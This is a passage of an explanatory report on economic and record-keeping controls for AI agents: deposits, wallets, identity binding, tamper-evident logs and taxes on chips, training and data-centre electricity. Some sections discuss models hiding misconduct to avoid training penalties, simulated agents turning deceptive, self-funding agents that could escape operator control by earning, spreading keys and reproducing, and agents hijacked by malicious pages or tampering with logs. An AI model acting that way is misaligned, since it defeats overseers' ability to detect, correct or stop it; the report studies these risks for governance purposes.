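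A wallet also limits an agent's spending to the amount the operator puts in. But Algithami (2026), in the survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, stresses that anyone who holds the signing key controls the money, and that nobody can reverse a completed payment. A company can dispute a card payment to a fraudulent supplier, but it loses the money if its agent pays in USDC, so it is wise to keep the balance small.

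*Hardening x402* (2026) warns that a payment gives the seller's payment server and the facilitator the web address of the purchase, a description and a reason, all in plain text. The public sees only a transfer from one wallet address to another, which looks like any other authorised USDC transfer. None of this necessarily includes the operator's name.

### How much agents are paying

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on the Base blockchain by October 2026. FintecDaily gives a total of more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million, when other blockchains are included. About 87 percent of the payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. The largest category was model inference, where an answer might cost 2 cents and a piece of code 8 cents.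 But the average payment across all blockchains was about 30 cents, so a minority of larger payments probably accounts for most of the money.

These counts may greatly overstate how much agents buy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, argue that the number of payments is the one measure an interested party can inflate almost for free. Someone with two wallets can send the same cent back and forth a million times and still have it at the end, because the facilitator covers the ledger's fees. The ledger doesn't show that one person controls both wallets, or whether an AI agent was involved. Estimates of the amount paid also vary widely. *Hardening x402* cites an annual rate of $600 million for early 2026, about twelve times the total FintecDaily gives for the whole period from the system's launch to September.

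Paying for a request also differs from putting up a deposit. Once the agent has paid its 2 cents, the supplier has no further leverage over it, and the agent cannot get its money back if the price list is wrong.

### Ceilings, bonds and escrow

Baxi's design limits how much an agent may put at risk. It ranks economic actions in tiers, from small pre-approved tasks, through contracts and hiring other agents, to the agent modifying itself, and each tier has a larger budget than the last. Three tests measure whether an agent keeps to its instructions when information is compressed, whether it resists made-up facts, and how it handles ethical dilemmas under pressure. The agent's lowest result decides its tier, so it can't make up for failing one test by excelling at the others.

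The design also discounts test results as they age, multiplying each score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the test and λ sets how fast the score decays. With λ at 0.01 per day, a figure chosen for illustration, an agent that scored 0.9 would fall below a threshold of 0.8 after 12 days and need a new test. Random audits, more frequent at higher tiers, would catch agents that get worse between tests.

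Every contract states a reward, a penalty and conditions that a machine can check. The penalties on an agent's open contracts cannot total more than its budget ceiling. An agent with a ceiling of $1,000 could hold four contracts with penalties of $250 each, and would have to finish one before taking a fifth.

Baxi proves that an agent's "economic exposure", meaning the penalties it might owe, can never exceed its ceiling. That ceiling does not limit the harm the agent might do. An agent with a $250 penalty in its contract could still pay a forged invoice for $40,000.

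The design offers several ways to make an agent pay. With a compute bond, the agent deposits chip time or credits for model calls and forfeits them if it breaks a contract or drops a tier. Since scores fade automatically, an operator might lose the bond just by being late for a test. A customer who has lost money would probably also prefer cash to chip time. With escrow, a third party holds the agent's reward until its work passes the check. An agent that breaks the terms loses the reward and owes a further penalty based on how serious the violation was. Escrow is cheap for the operator because it holds back money the agent hasn't yet earned, but the amount is often small. If a client pays $12 for the chair job and the agent orders ten times too many chairs, the $12 in escrow would cover little of the loss.

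Baxi leaves to future work how these mechanisms would work in detail, what the thresholds should be, and who should set them. Nobody has yet tried the system, even in simulation. It also excludes any job whose result a machine can't check, such as business strategy or open-ended research.

One of its main claims is that agents gain more from becoming more robust than from becoming more capable. Baxi's proof relies on the convenient assumption that all the agents that qualify for a tier share its work equally. In a real market, the more capable ones would presumably win more of it.

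### How large a deposit has to be

The size of an effective deposit depends on what an operator could gain by cheating. Let g be the gain, p the chance that someone catches the cheat, S the deposit, and V the future earnings that the operator would lose with the agent's good name. Cheating is a bad bet when the expected loss is larger than the gain:

p(S + V) > g

If the gain is $1,000 and the chance of being caught is 20 percent, S and V together must exceed $5,000. The table shows the deposit needed for the same gain at other chances of being caught.

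| Chance of being caught | S + V must exceed | Deposit needed if V is $4,000 | Deposit needed if V is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 | none | more than $2,000 |
| 20% | $5,000 | more than $1,000 | more than $5,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | more than $16,000 | more than $20,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | more than $96,000 | more than $100,000 |

If a marketplace raises the chance of catching a cheat from 5 to 20 percent, it can ask every operator for a deposit that is $15,000 smaller. Making cheats repay what they took lowers the required total further, from $5,000 to $4,000 at a 20 percent chance of being caught.

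The deposit costs honest operators money too. At 5 percent a year, tying up $5,000 for 30 days while customers check the work costs about $20.50, twice the $10 bill for the chair job. If the marketplace also wrongly takes the deposit on one honest job in a thousand, operators lose another $5 per job on average, not counting any damage to their reputation.

### Identities that operators can throw away

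An operator that cheats can often return under a new name, so V is only what it loses while rebuilding. If a new agent can win the same customers within a week, V is about a week's earnings, and nearly all the deterrence has to come from the deposit.

*Tempting the Agent* describes how a good reputation can make cheating more attractive, because it brings in business that a dishonest agent can steal from. In the paper's basic settings, an honest agent keeps 6 percent of the money it handles as a fee, while a dishonest one can take 70 percent and leave.

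Suppose a well-regarded agent handles $1,000 in each period and would have to spend $50 to restart. For simplicity, assume its business stays constant and a new identity would earn almost nothing. If the operator values next period's income at 90 percent of this period's, a $60 fee each period is worth $600 in total. Stealing pays more, at $650 ($700 minus the $50 restart cost). When the same agent was less trusted and handled only $400 per period, its fees were worth $240, and stealing would have brought in $230 after the restart cost. The operator would therefore behave well while the agent was building up trust and steal once it had enough.

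A more patient operator would stay honest. If it values next period's income at 95 percent of this period's, the $60 fee each period is worth $1,200 in total, compared with $650 from stealing. A deposit can keep the impatient operator honest too. If the agent must put up 20 percent of what it handles, stealing brings in only $450. Tying up the $200 deposit costs 3 percent per period, which reduces the fee to $54, but the fees are then worth $540 in total, still more than the operator would gain by stealing.

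In the model, larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into the quality of their work, because each extra customer means another deposit to finance. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can even increase the temptation to steal for agents that handle a lot of business, though in the simplest case it never leads an honest agent to steal. *Tempting the Agent* suggests paying interest on deposits or accepting assets with few other uses.

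Judging by the model, a marketplace deters more misconduct by forcing an agent that cheats to start over with a new identity than by letting it keep its identity with a lower score, because the agent then loses its long track record as well as its score.

### An agent that pays to keep running

Deposits and fees attach a cost to particular jobs, whereas *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) attaches one to the agent's continued operation. The agent is a tiny neural network, with 416 parameters, that works on a test version of the Solana blockchain. In each cycle it takes in some numbers, computes a response and submits a record of the step. A program on the blockchain then deducts 10,000 lamports, the smallest unit of Solana's currency, from the agent's account. Once the balance falls to 10 million lamports, the program rejects any further steps.

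In the longest run, the balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million lamports over 168 cycles, which left enough for 32 more. Suzuki tested the stopping rule by draining a second agent's account, and the program rejected that agent's next step. Even the operator cannot withdraw money from such an account, because only the program's deduction can reduce the balance.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works, though under easy conditions. The test currency is free and worthless, and the agent earns nothing. Anyone can top up the account, so a person who wanted a harmful agent to continue could pay for it. Suzuki also says that a stopping rule attached from outside doesn't give the agent a norm of its own. Such a rule stops the agent much as a prepaid electricity meter cuts off a washing machine.

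### Whether a cost can bear on an AI

When an agent loses money, it is clearer to ask who or what would change as a result. Much of the writing on agent markets instead describes agents as if they minded the loss.

The operator often loses the deposit. If a company forfeits $5,000, its managers have a reason to fix the agent, replace it or watch it more closely. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, likewise holds that the legal principal remains a person or an institution even when software acts. In *Tempting the Agent*, the decision-maker can be either the agent or whoever controls it. The paper's results make most sense for an operator who plans a fraud, and fit badly when a fraudster fools an honest company's agent with a forged invoice, because nobody at the company chose to cheat. A deposit may still encourage the company to add checks in advance, but it can't deter a mistake as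 the agent makes it.

A budget limit works even if no one cares about the cost. If an agent has $15 in its wallet and gets stuck in a loop at 5 cents a call, it will stop after 300 calls, whatever it is trying to do. But the limit does not prevent a harmful action that costs 5 cents.

The most ambitious idea is to make the system itself tend to avoid losses. The operator could mention the deposit in the agent's instructions, and a model trained to look after its operator's interests might then act more carefully. Or the developer could penalise losses during training, which would adjust the model's parameters. A deduction from a wallet during ordinary use doesn't adjust them, so an agent with no memory of the loss would act the same way next time.

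Training with penalties has a serious weakness, because the developer can penalise only the misconduct it detects. A model can learn to avoid the penalty by behaving well or by hiding its misconduct, and hiding it lowers p in the deterrence condition. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that deceive people to collect a reward without doing the work the reward was meant for.

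*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a simulated economy in which 31.4 percent of the agents became deceptive during crises, although nobody had rewarded deception. The deceptive agents gained wealth 234 percent faster than the honest ones. Ruan concludes that agents need institutions to enforce the rules. The result may also be a reason to be cautious about giving agents wealth to pursue.

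For now, the safest reading is that a deposit puts pressure on the operator and a wallet limits the agent. Neither requires the AI to care about money.

### Paying only when there is harm

If the pressure falls on operators anyway, the law could apply it without requiring a deposit. Under ordinary liability, an operator pays nothing unless an action causes harm, and then compensates the victim. Requiring insurance, as many countries do for drivers, makes sure the money is available.

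Suppose one chair order in 10,000 causes a $40,000 loss. If each job needs its own $5,000 deposit for 30 days, the operators together give up about $205,000 in interest, and the forfeited deposit covers only an eighth of the victim's loss. Liability would cost them $40,000 plus legal expenses, and insurance would cost $4 a job plus the insurer's overheads. These figures are invented and leave out any fraud that the deposits prevent, but they show how expensive it can be to secure every action in advance when very few cause harm.

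An insurance premium can also reflect an agent's risk more closely than a charge on tokens or calls. An insurer might charge almost nothing for an agent that only compares prices, and much more once the agent can place orders. But insurers need records of past losses to set premiums, and few exist for AI agents so far. A fully insured operator also has less reason to be careful.

Liability fails when the victim can't find the operator, can't prove what the agent did, or wins a judgment against someone with no money. It also deters too little when most harm goes undetected, because an operator who has to compensate only one victim in five pays for a fifth of the damage.

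Gong's account of finance helps show where each approach fits. In conventional finance, institutions have to check identities, open accounts and agree on who is liable before an agent can trade. On a blockchain, a wallet controlled by software can trade without any of those steps. Victims may then have nobody to sue, and a deposit could be the only money they can recover.

Ruan would make agents "legally identifiable business entities" with stakes to lose. That could leave victims worse off if the operator were not liable for losses beyond the agent's stake. If an agent-company with a $5,000 deposit and no other assets caused a $40,000 loss, the victim could not collect the other $35,000.

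### Rich operators, and agents that are hard to stop

The obvious complaint about deposits is that they favour the rich. A large company could easily put up $5,000, but a student with a good agent might not have it, and few small firms could spare the $376,000 deposit in *AgentCity*'s high-risk example. Operators who can afford more deposits can also take on more jobs and so build reputations faster.

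Tomašev and colleagues have a partial answer. Building on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on fair distribution, they would give every user the same starting amount of the agents' currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. They admit that more capable agents might still bid more cleverly. A marketplace could also give every operator the same free deposit. But an operator who forfeited it would lose nothing of its own, so the deposit would deter little unless the marketplace refused to replace it.

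Ruan proposes a progressive anti-monopoly tax alongside the stakes. However, Ruan's NetX Foundation promotes the digital coin on which the scheme runs, so it has an interest in such a system. A more ordinary solution is an insurer that guarantees the deposit for a fee, as surety companies do for builders. At an illustrative rate of 2 percent, the student would pay $100 instead of putting up $5,000. Small operators could also start with low-risk jobs that need small deposits.

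The other objection is about control. An agent that has to pay for its own operation needs an income, and an agent with an income no longer depends on anyone who might cut off its funds. This is a problem even if the agent has no wish to survive. If many agents run under such a rule, those that happen to make money will continue and the others will stop, whether or not the money comes from anything useful. Suzuki describes an earlier program on the Ethereum blockchain that paid for copies of itself by selling digital collectibles to people.

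Suzuki takes this danger seriously. At present the operator can stop the experimental agent by switching off the computer that runs it, even though Suzuki has permanently given up the power to change its rules on the blockchain. Each planned extension would remove some of that control. With its own earnings and its secret key spread across several computers, the agent would not depend on its funder or on any single host. Another extension would let it reproduce. Suzuki argues that agents should be able to earn and reproduce only after there is a safeguard that lets a group of independent parties vote to pause them. Nobody has built that safeguard yet.

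A simpler precaution is to send the agent's earnings to its operator, who then decides each week whether to refill the wallet. The agent would still pay for what it used, and it would stop if the operator did nothing.

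## The case for records without a charge

An operator who refills an agent's wallet every week knows how much the agent spent, but not what it did with the money. Some designers would make agents traceable directly, by giving each one an identity that others can check and keeping a log of what it does. A charge then looks like extra work. If the chair company already has a signed record naming the agent, its operator, the time and the tokens, a $1 tax on the job would require setting a rate, filing a return and arguing about exemptions, without adding any information about the agent.

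InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues, describes such a record in detail. Its protocol includes optional terms for payment, but the records work the same way without payment.

Logging takes little computing. *Soei* (2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that write software. Its developers tested the system on 45 real work sessions. One core of a laptop processed about 42,000 events in 2.3 seconds and saved them in less than half a second. When the testers altered one entry, the system detected the change. The human work is probably a larger burden than the computing, since somebody has to issue identities, check them and decide who may read the logs.

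### Knowing which agent acted

A model's name doesn't identify its user. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines a break-in where the logs show an intruder calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". Anthropic may have made the model, but someone else probably sent it. The paper calls the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin identity", and argues that nobody can assess negligence without it.

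In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed giving each instance of a system, such as one chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own tail number. Two instances of the same model can have different users, tools and memories, so a single identifier for the model wouldn't distinguish them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. An agent's identifier could include that link and certificates about matters such as which tools the agent may use. It could also connect the agent to any sub-agents it creates. An API key can't do this because it works with only one service.

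Binding an agent to a legal identity would make it harder for an operator to cheat and return under a new name. The operator's name needn't be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when someone has a good reason to ask, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They are more cautious about certificates, citing a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and a study that found the certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

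More recent work largely follows the same approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes traceable identity among its principles and recommends credentials that expire and that an agent can't pass on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identifiers precise enough to distinguish otherwise identical agents.

None of this helps much if the operator never registers the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace such agents using "canaries", distinctive pieces of content that an investigator leaves where the agent will read them. The vendor hosting the model can then search its sessions for that content and find the account behind the agent. This requires no universal register, but it only works when a vendor hosts the model.

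### InterSAGE's usage record

The chair job averages 10,000 tokens per call. The table shows what InterSAGE would record for one such call, with invented values.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The identifier of the agent that used the tokens | Purchasing agent 17 |
| Session | The session in which the agent was working | Session 4021 |
| Provider and model | Who ran the model, and which version | Provider X, model Y |
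| Input tokens | The amount the model read | 9,000 |
| Output tokens | The amount the model wrote | 1,000 |
| Time | The date and time in a common time zone | 3 December, 10:42 |
| Delegation chain | Every agent from the one that started the job to this one | Purchasing agent 17 only |
| Signature | A code that shows who signed the entry and whether anyone has changed it | A long string of characters |

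The agent's identifier leads to an identity card that names the developer, the software package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. Each of these has its own signature, so a thief who takes over the operator's account can't pass off different software as the original.

A protected part of the system, which Zou and colleagues call the kernel, holds the agent's signing key and signs each entry. The agent never handles the key. Even if a malicious web page takes control of the agent, the agent can't rewrite its past records.

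The record has no field for price, electricity or purpose. It also counts stored and new input together, so two versions of the chair job could have identical usage records even if one cost more than twice as much.

A separate log records each of the agent's actions, with its details and result. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry (a short code computed from its contents), so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. Both logs contain the agent's identifier and session, so an investigator can match the tokens to the actions.

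A valid signature doesn't make an action good. If an agent with permission to pay suppliers pays a forged invoice, the log will correctly show an authorised payment. The scheme also depends on an honest registry and a secure kernel. Zou and colleagues present it as a design and leave formal proofs and performance tests to later work.

### When one agent hires another

Suppose the chair company's purchasing agent, A, hires agent B to compare suppliers, and B hires agent C to read the suppliers' delivery terms. The three agents together use the job's 2 million tokens.

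| Agent | Delegation chain in its records | Tokens | Cost at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 400,000 | $2 |
| B | A → B | 600,000 | $3 |
| C | A → B → C | 1,000,000 | $5 |

To find out who should pay for C's tokens, an accountant looks at the start of C's chain and finds A. A's identity card lists the operator, so the chair company pays the $5. The records whose chains start with A add up to the full $10, and those whose chains include B add up to $8, the cost of handing the comparison to B.

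The chain also limits what each agent can do. B can give C only permissions that B has, and C's identity card can't outlast B's. If the company cancels A's card, this also cancels B's and C's.

"Hire" is a loose word here, because InterSAGE only lets an agent delegate to others within the same organisation. If B belonged to an outside research firm, the chain for C's tokens would start with B and lead to that firm. The chair company would pay the firm's price and might never learn that C existed. Companies usually deal with contractors this way, and it works well enough for costs. It works less well after an accident, when an investigator may need both companies' records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists as an open problem how several parties who each hold part of the evidence can reach a joint finding without giving any one of them the whole record.

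### Looking for use that nobody recorded

A signed log can be accurate and still leave out half of a company's AI use. In *The Two-Ledger Model*, Acharya (2026) proposes checking the logs against the bills.

Acharya starts with a company that wants to know how much AI it used on one customer's order. The provider's bill doesn't show this, because it groups usage by product and period, and the provider never sees the order number. The company's own logs list each model call but not the price the company negotiated. Acharya would keep two ledgers, one for the bills and one with a row for every call. Most rows would come from a gateway, software through which the company routes its calls. The rows would list stored input and reasoning tokens separately, and would never include prompts or answers.

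The software then matches each call to an order. It first looks for a signed tag that agents pass along with the work. Failing that, it looks for a tracking number in the call or in messages between agents, then for an order number and a plausible time. As a last resort, it makes a statistical guess based on details such as timing and which agent was involved. Each row records the matching method and a confidence level. Calls with only a weak match go into a shared pool.

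At the end of the month, the company compares the two ledgers:

unexplained remainder = amount billed − cost of recorded calls

Some of the remainder has innocent causes, such as a price change, a call that falls into the next month's bill, or reserved capacity nobody used. The rest is AI use that someone bought without recording it. In Acharya's invented example, 7.4 percent of one provider's bill is unexplained. Price changes account for 1.1 points, timing for 0.8 and idle capacity for 1.5. The other 4 points, or $400 on a $10,000 bill, come from a team that bought model calls directly on a company card.

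Acharya tested the method on 20,000 simulated transactions. Even with no tracking numbers in the calls, it matched 99.8 percent of spending to an order, though it put about 4.4 percent of spending on the wrong one. In a harder test, 7.6 percent went to the wrong order. Raising the required confidence removed those errors but sent 15.6 percent of spending to the pool. When Acharya added unrecorded use to the simulated bills, the method estimated its share to within 0.24 percentage points. It also detected a provider overcharging by 3 percent on one product.

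Acharya says the study is a simulation, not a field study. He chose its settings rather than measuring them in a real company, and a field pilot is still the next step.

The method can only find use that appears on a bill. If an employee uses a free chatbot, or an engineer runs an open-weight model on a spare computer, there may be no bill to compare with the logs. The remainder also shows only the provider and product, not who used them or why. And the check depends on money, which is awkward for anyone who thinks payment adds no knowledge, although the ordinary price is enough without a tax or deposit.

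### What law and standards require

Operators need a reason to keep records that might later be used against them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests that banks and other services could refuse agents without identifiers. Courts could also take good record-keeping into account when deciding how much an operator owes.

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act gives more detail only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

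These duties have not started. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the amendment did not change the wording of Article 12. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

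Article 12 does not require logs to include tokens, electricity or cost. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the computing resources it needs, but this describes the system in general and does not record what each task used. The chair company would probably have no duty to log its agent's task, because buying office chairs isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though it would have one if the agent were screening job applicants, which is on the list.

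Even a detailed technical log may not show what went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't meet the Act's requirements when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused roles or poor supervision. For example, a log might show that a manager approved a forged invoice, but not whether the manager thought someone else had checked it.

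Standards bodies and industry groups are also working on agent records. A security control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for tracing security-related actions to the entity on whose behalf they are taken, as quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026). AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a NIST centre still sees gaps in protecting such logs from tampering, including by the agents themselves. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no technical standard covered delegation end to end and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity.

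As the papers describe them, none of these requirements involves recording cost. FOCUS, an open standard for technology bills, comes closest to combining cost and identity. Acharya reports that version 1.5, due in December 2026, should cover AI tokens and identify the person, program or agent behind a charge. Companies could then see which agent incurred a charge, but still not which order it was working on.

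### What the logs give away

The strongest reason to hesitate about keeping records is privacy. People ask AI systems about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and agents can read their files. Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that as agents take over more of people's tasks, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. Governments or AI companies could use it for surveillance. The paper adds that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

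The *Soei* tests show how easily secrets get into logs. The developers found 1,326 raw records, from 16 of the 45 sessions, that contained text resembling passwords or access keys. People had typed only 44 of them, and the other 1,282 were messages and commands in which agents repeated secrets they had come across. *Soei* filters such text before saving anything, and its own log contained no matches. A filter can still miss a secret in a form it doesn't recognise, and it may not remove an embarrassing question.

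Some features that make a log trustworthy also make it dangerous. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log is designed to be hard to change, so personal data may stay in it for years. Encrypting the log keeps outsiders from reading it but often leaves the key with the company under audit.

How much detail an investigator needs depends on the question. Suppose the investigator wants to know why the agent paid the forged $40,000 invoice.

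| What the company keeps | What the investigator can learn | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | How many tokens the company used that day | Very little about any person |
| Usage records without content | Which agents were running, when, and for whom | Who uses which agents, and when |
| Full logs | What the invoice said, how the agent handled it, and who approved the payment | Potentially everything people asked and every file the agents read |
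| Sealed logs | The same as full logs, but only for the entries someone opens | Times and other outline data, unless the keys leak too |

Totals are enough for studying electricity use or checking a tax return, but they don't help anyone find the payment. Usage records narrow the search to a few agents but can't show whether the agent misread the invoice or a manager told it to pay. They can also reveal a lot about someone's private life without quoting any conversation, as when an entry shows that a person's assistant consulted a divorce-advice agent at 2 a.m.

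Sealed logs look like the best compromise for serious incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* would let investigators see identifiable records when they show a compelling need, possibly with approval from an independent adjudicator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a way to open only the relevant entries. The main log contains hashes and outline data, while the contents are encrypted and stored separately. A master secret produces a key for each period, and that key produces a key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't derive the others from them. The hashes let the auditor check that nobody has altered the contents.

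The operator still controls the keys. It could refuse to hand them over or delete the contents of an incriminating entry, although the hash would still show that something was missing. A court could order it to cooperate, but anyone who obtains the key for a period can open every event in it, including those unrelated to the case. Shorter periods would limit the exposure, but the master secret would still open everything.

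## The case for charging something else, or nothing

An electricity tax requires little more than a meter reading, so it avoids the identities, signatures and access rules that a usage record needs. That simplicity appeals to people who want AI to carry a cost but doubt that anyone can count what it does. They would charge for things that are large and hard to hide, such as data centres, chips and the training of new models. Other critics think any charge aimed only at AI is a mistake.

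### Training runs and chips

Mowshowitz prefers a tax on training, and he would make it grow faster than the size of the training run. Suppose the tax rises with the square of the compute. A developer that uses ten times as much compute as a rival would owe 100 times as much tax, so it would have a strong reason to train a smaller model.

Mowshowitz also thinks this tax would be easier to enforce than a tax on calls, which would have to reach every computer able to run a model. Large training runs are few and need enormous numbers of chips. If officials miss one, they can still check whether anyone paid the tax on any model in use. He admits that someone would have to detect and monitor the training, but he expects people to avoid the tax in ways he would prefer, which presumably means training smaller models.

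A steep rate would encourage developers to split up their training runs. Under the squared tax, ten separate runs of a tenth the size would together owe only a tenth as much as one big run. Developers often make a new model by training an old one further, so the law would have to count the compute used to train every earlier model it was built from. Mowshowitz was also writing in 2023, before developers learned to get much more out of a model by letting it reason for longer in use. A tax on training alone would encourage them to do more of that.

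His other suggestion is to tax the chips, either once at manufacture or sale, or repeatedly, or both. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the price of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at $30,000. An illustrative one-off tax of 10 percent would be $3,000, or about 9 cents an hour over four years of constant use. If the chip and its cooling draw about 1 kilowatt, the chair job takes one chip-hour, so the tax would add about 9 cents to its $10 bill.

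### A cent per kilowatt-hour

Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102) in the US House of Representatives on 13 August 2026. The bill would tax data centres 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. It covers any facility that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information and has a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. The tax isn't limited to AI, so a data centre that stores bank records or streams films would pay the same rate.

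Only facilities above the 1-megawatt threshold pay, and they pay on all their electricity. A 1-megawatt site running at full power all year would owe nothing, while a 1.1-megawatt site doing the same would owe about $96,000. The bill doesn't specify whether two neighbouring buildings count as one facility, which could matter a lot to anyone planning a site near the threshold.

*Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), a press release from her office, projects that the tax would raise about $1.76 billion a year from current electricity use. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or an average draw of about 20 gigawatts. Bornstein and Bedi cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 15 percent more electricity each year for the rest of the decade. If American use grew at that rate, the tax would raise over $3 billion a year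 within four years.

The chair job uses 1 kilowatt-hour, so the tax would add 1 cent, or a tenth of a percent of the bill. The company buying the chairs would not notice, but the data centre would. If it pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity bill would rise by an eighth. The tax would hardly affect chatbots. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts, so the tax would come to $8,500 a day. That estimate uses 2025 figures for short questions and leaves out training, and agents use far more electricity than short questions do.

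H.R. 10102 would be a crude way to tax pollution, because a data centre with its own solar panels would pay the same rate as one that burns gas. Bornstein and Bedi make this objection to an earlier proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and add that companies might move to avoid it. Salinas's stated aim is instead to spare communities from "footing the bill" for data centres. But H.R. 10102 would split the money equally among five federal funds, for conservation, low-cost housing, toxic waste sites, roads and energy loans, and reserve none of it for the towns where the data centres stand.

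According to LegiScan (2026), the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* has one sponsor and has been referred to three committees. A plan from the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) also targets data centres. It would end the tax incentives for building them and add a tax that, according to Leddy, would apply to the operators' gross receipts. The staff chose data centres partly because they consider this an "administrable" way to raise money.

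### Permits for computation

Bornstein and Bedi would use permits instead of a tax. In an ordinary cap-and-trade scheme, a government issues permits for a fixed amount of pollution, and a company that pollutes less than its permits allow can sell the unused ones. Their version would limit the power a company may use each year to run models for consumers. They leave out training because they fear a cap would hold back research. The scheme would cover only companies above a certain number of FLOPs, and those that exceeded their allowance would pay a heavy penalty.

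The permits would be free, so that companies have less reason to move abroad. The government would allot them by a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

permits = computation × benchmark × assistance factor

Computation is the number of FLOPs the company performs, perhaps averaged over recent years. The benchmark is the energy an efficient company needs per FLOP. The paper expresses it in watts, which measure power, but the formula requires energy. The assistance factor is normally 1, though the government could raise it for a company that runs on hydropower or lower it for one that broke the rules last year.

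Suppose two companies do the same amount of computation, and each receives permits for the 100 million kilowatt-hours that the benchmark allows for it. The company with efficient chips uses 80 million and can sell permits for the other 20 million. The one with older chips uses 120 million and has to buy permits for the extra 20 million.

Despite its name, the scheme doesn't cap the total. If both companies double their computation, the formula eventually doubles their permits. A stricter benchmark only requires less energy per FLOP, so a company that meets it can perform as many FLOPs as before, although Bornstein and Bedi expect the number to fall. The formula also does little to encourage the efficiency they admire most. They praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for matching leading models at a fraction of the cost, which it did partly by computing less. A company that halved the FLOPs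 behind each answer would have spare permits for a year or two before the formula halved its allotment.

The paper does contain a proof that companies in the scheme compute less. In its model, a company wants to reduce its AI's errors, which shrink in proportion to 1/x^k, where x is the number of FLOPs and k sets how quickly extra computation helps. Each FLOP costs a. Without the scheme, the company's best choice is

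x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits that trade at a price of b per FLOP, it becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and a permit sells for 21 percent of the cost of the FLOP it covers, computation falls by about 9 percent. It falls even though the company received its permits for free, because using a permit means giving up the chance to sell it. The number of permits the company received doesn't affect the size of the fall.

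In the proof, the permit price works exactly like a tax of b on every FLOP, and Bornstein and Bedi assume that price instead of deriving it. In a real market, the price would depend on how many permits the government issued. If it issued more than companies needed, the price would fall to zero and the reduction would disappear. The proof also covers one company in one year with a fixed stock of permits, whereas under the allotment formula, extra computation this year could earn extra permits later. The company in the proof has no customers, so it gains nothing by answering more questions, though that is the main reason real companies buy more chips.

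### What a meter can trace

| Charge | What the collector has to know | Where the record leads | Added to the chair job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on training | Compute used to train a model | The developer | Depends on how the developer spreads the cost |
| 10 percent tax on chips | Each chip's price and buyer | The chip's buyer | About 9 cents |
| H.R. 10102 | Electricity used on the site | The building | 1 cent |
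| Cap-and-trade | A company's yearly energy and FLOPs for inference | The company | Depends on the permit price |

None of these records identifies a particular action. A 100-megawatt data centre at full load uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, and its meter can't show which of them were used when an AI system bought office chairs and which when it paid a forged invoice. The records may not even identify the right company. H.R. 10102 imposes its tax "on each data center", and many data centres rent space to several firms. Chips often belong to a cloud company that rents them to thousands of customers.

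If the only aim is to measure how much electricity AI uses, a meter may be better than a token count, since it also captures training, cooling and idle machines. The tracking that Mowshowitz expects from a chip tax could help a government find out who is able to train a dangerous model, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whose agent did what.

### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

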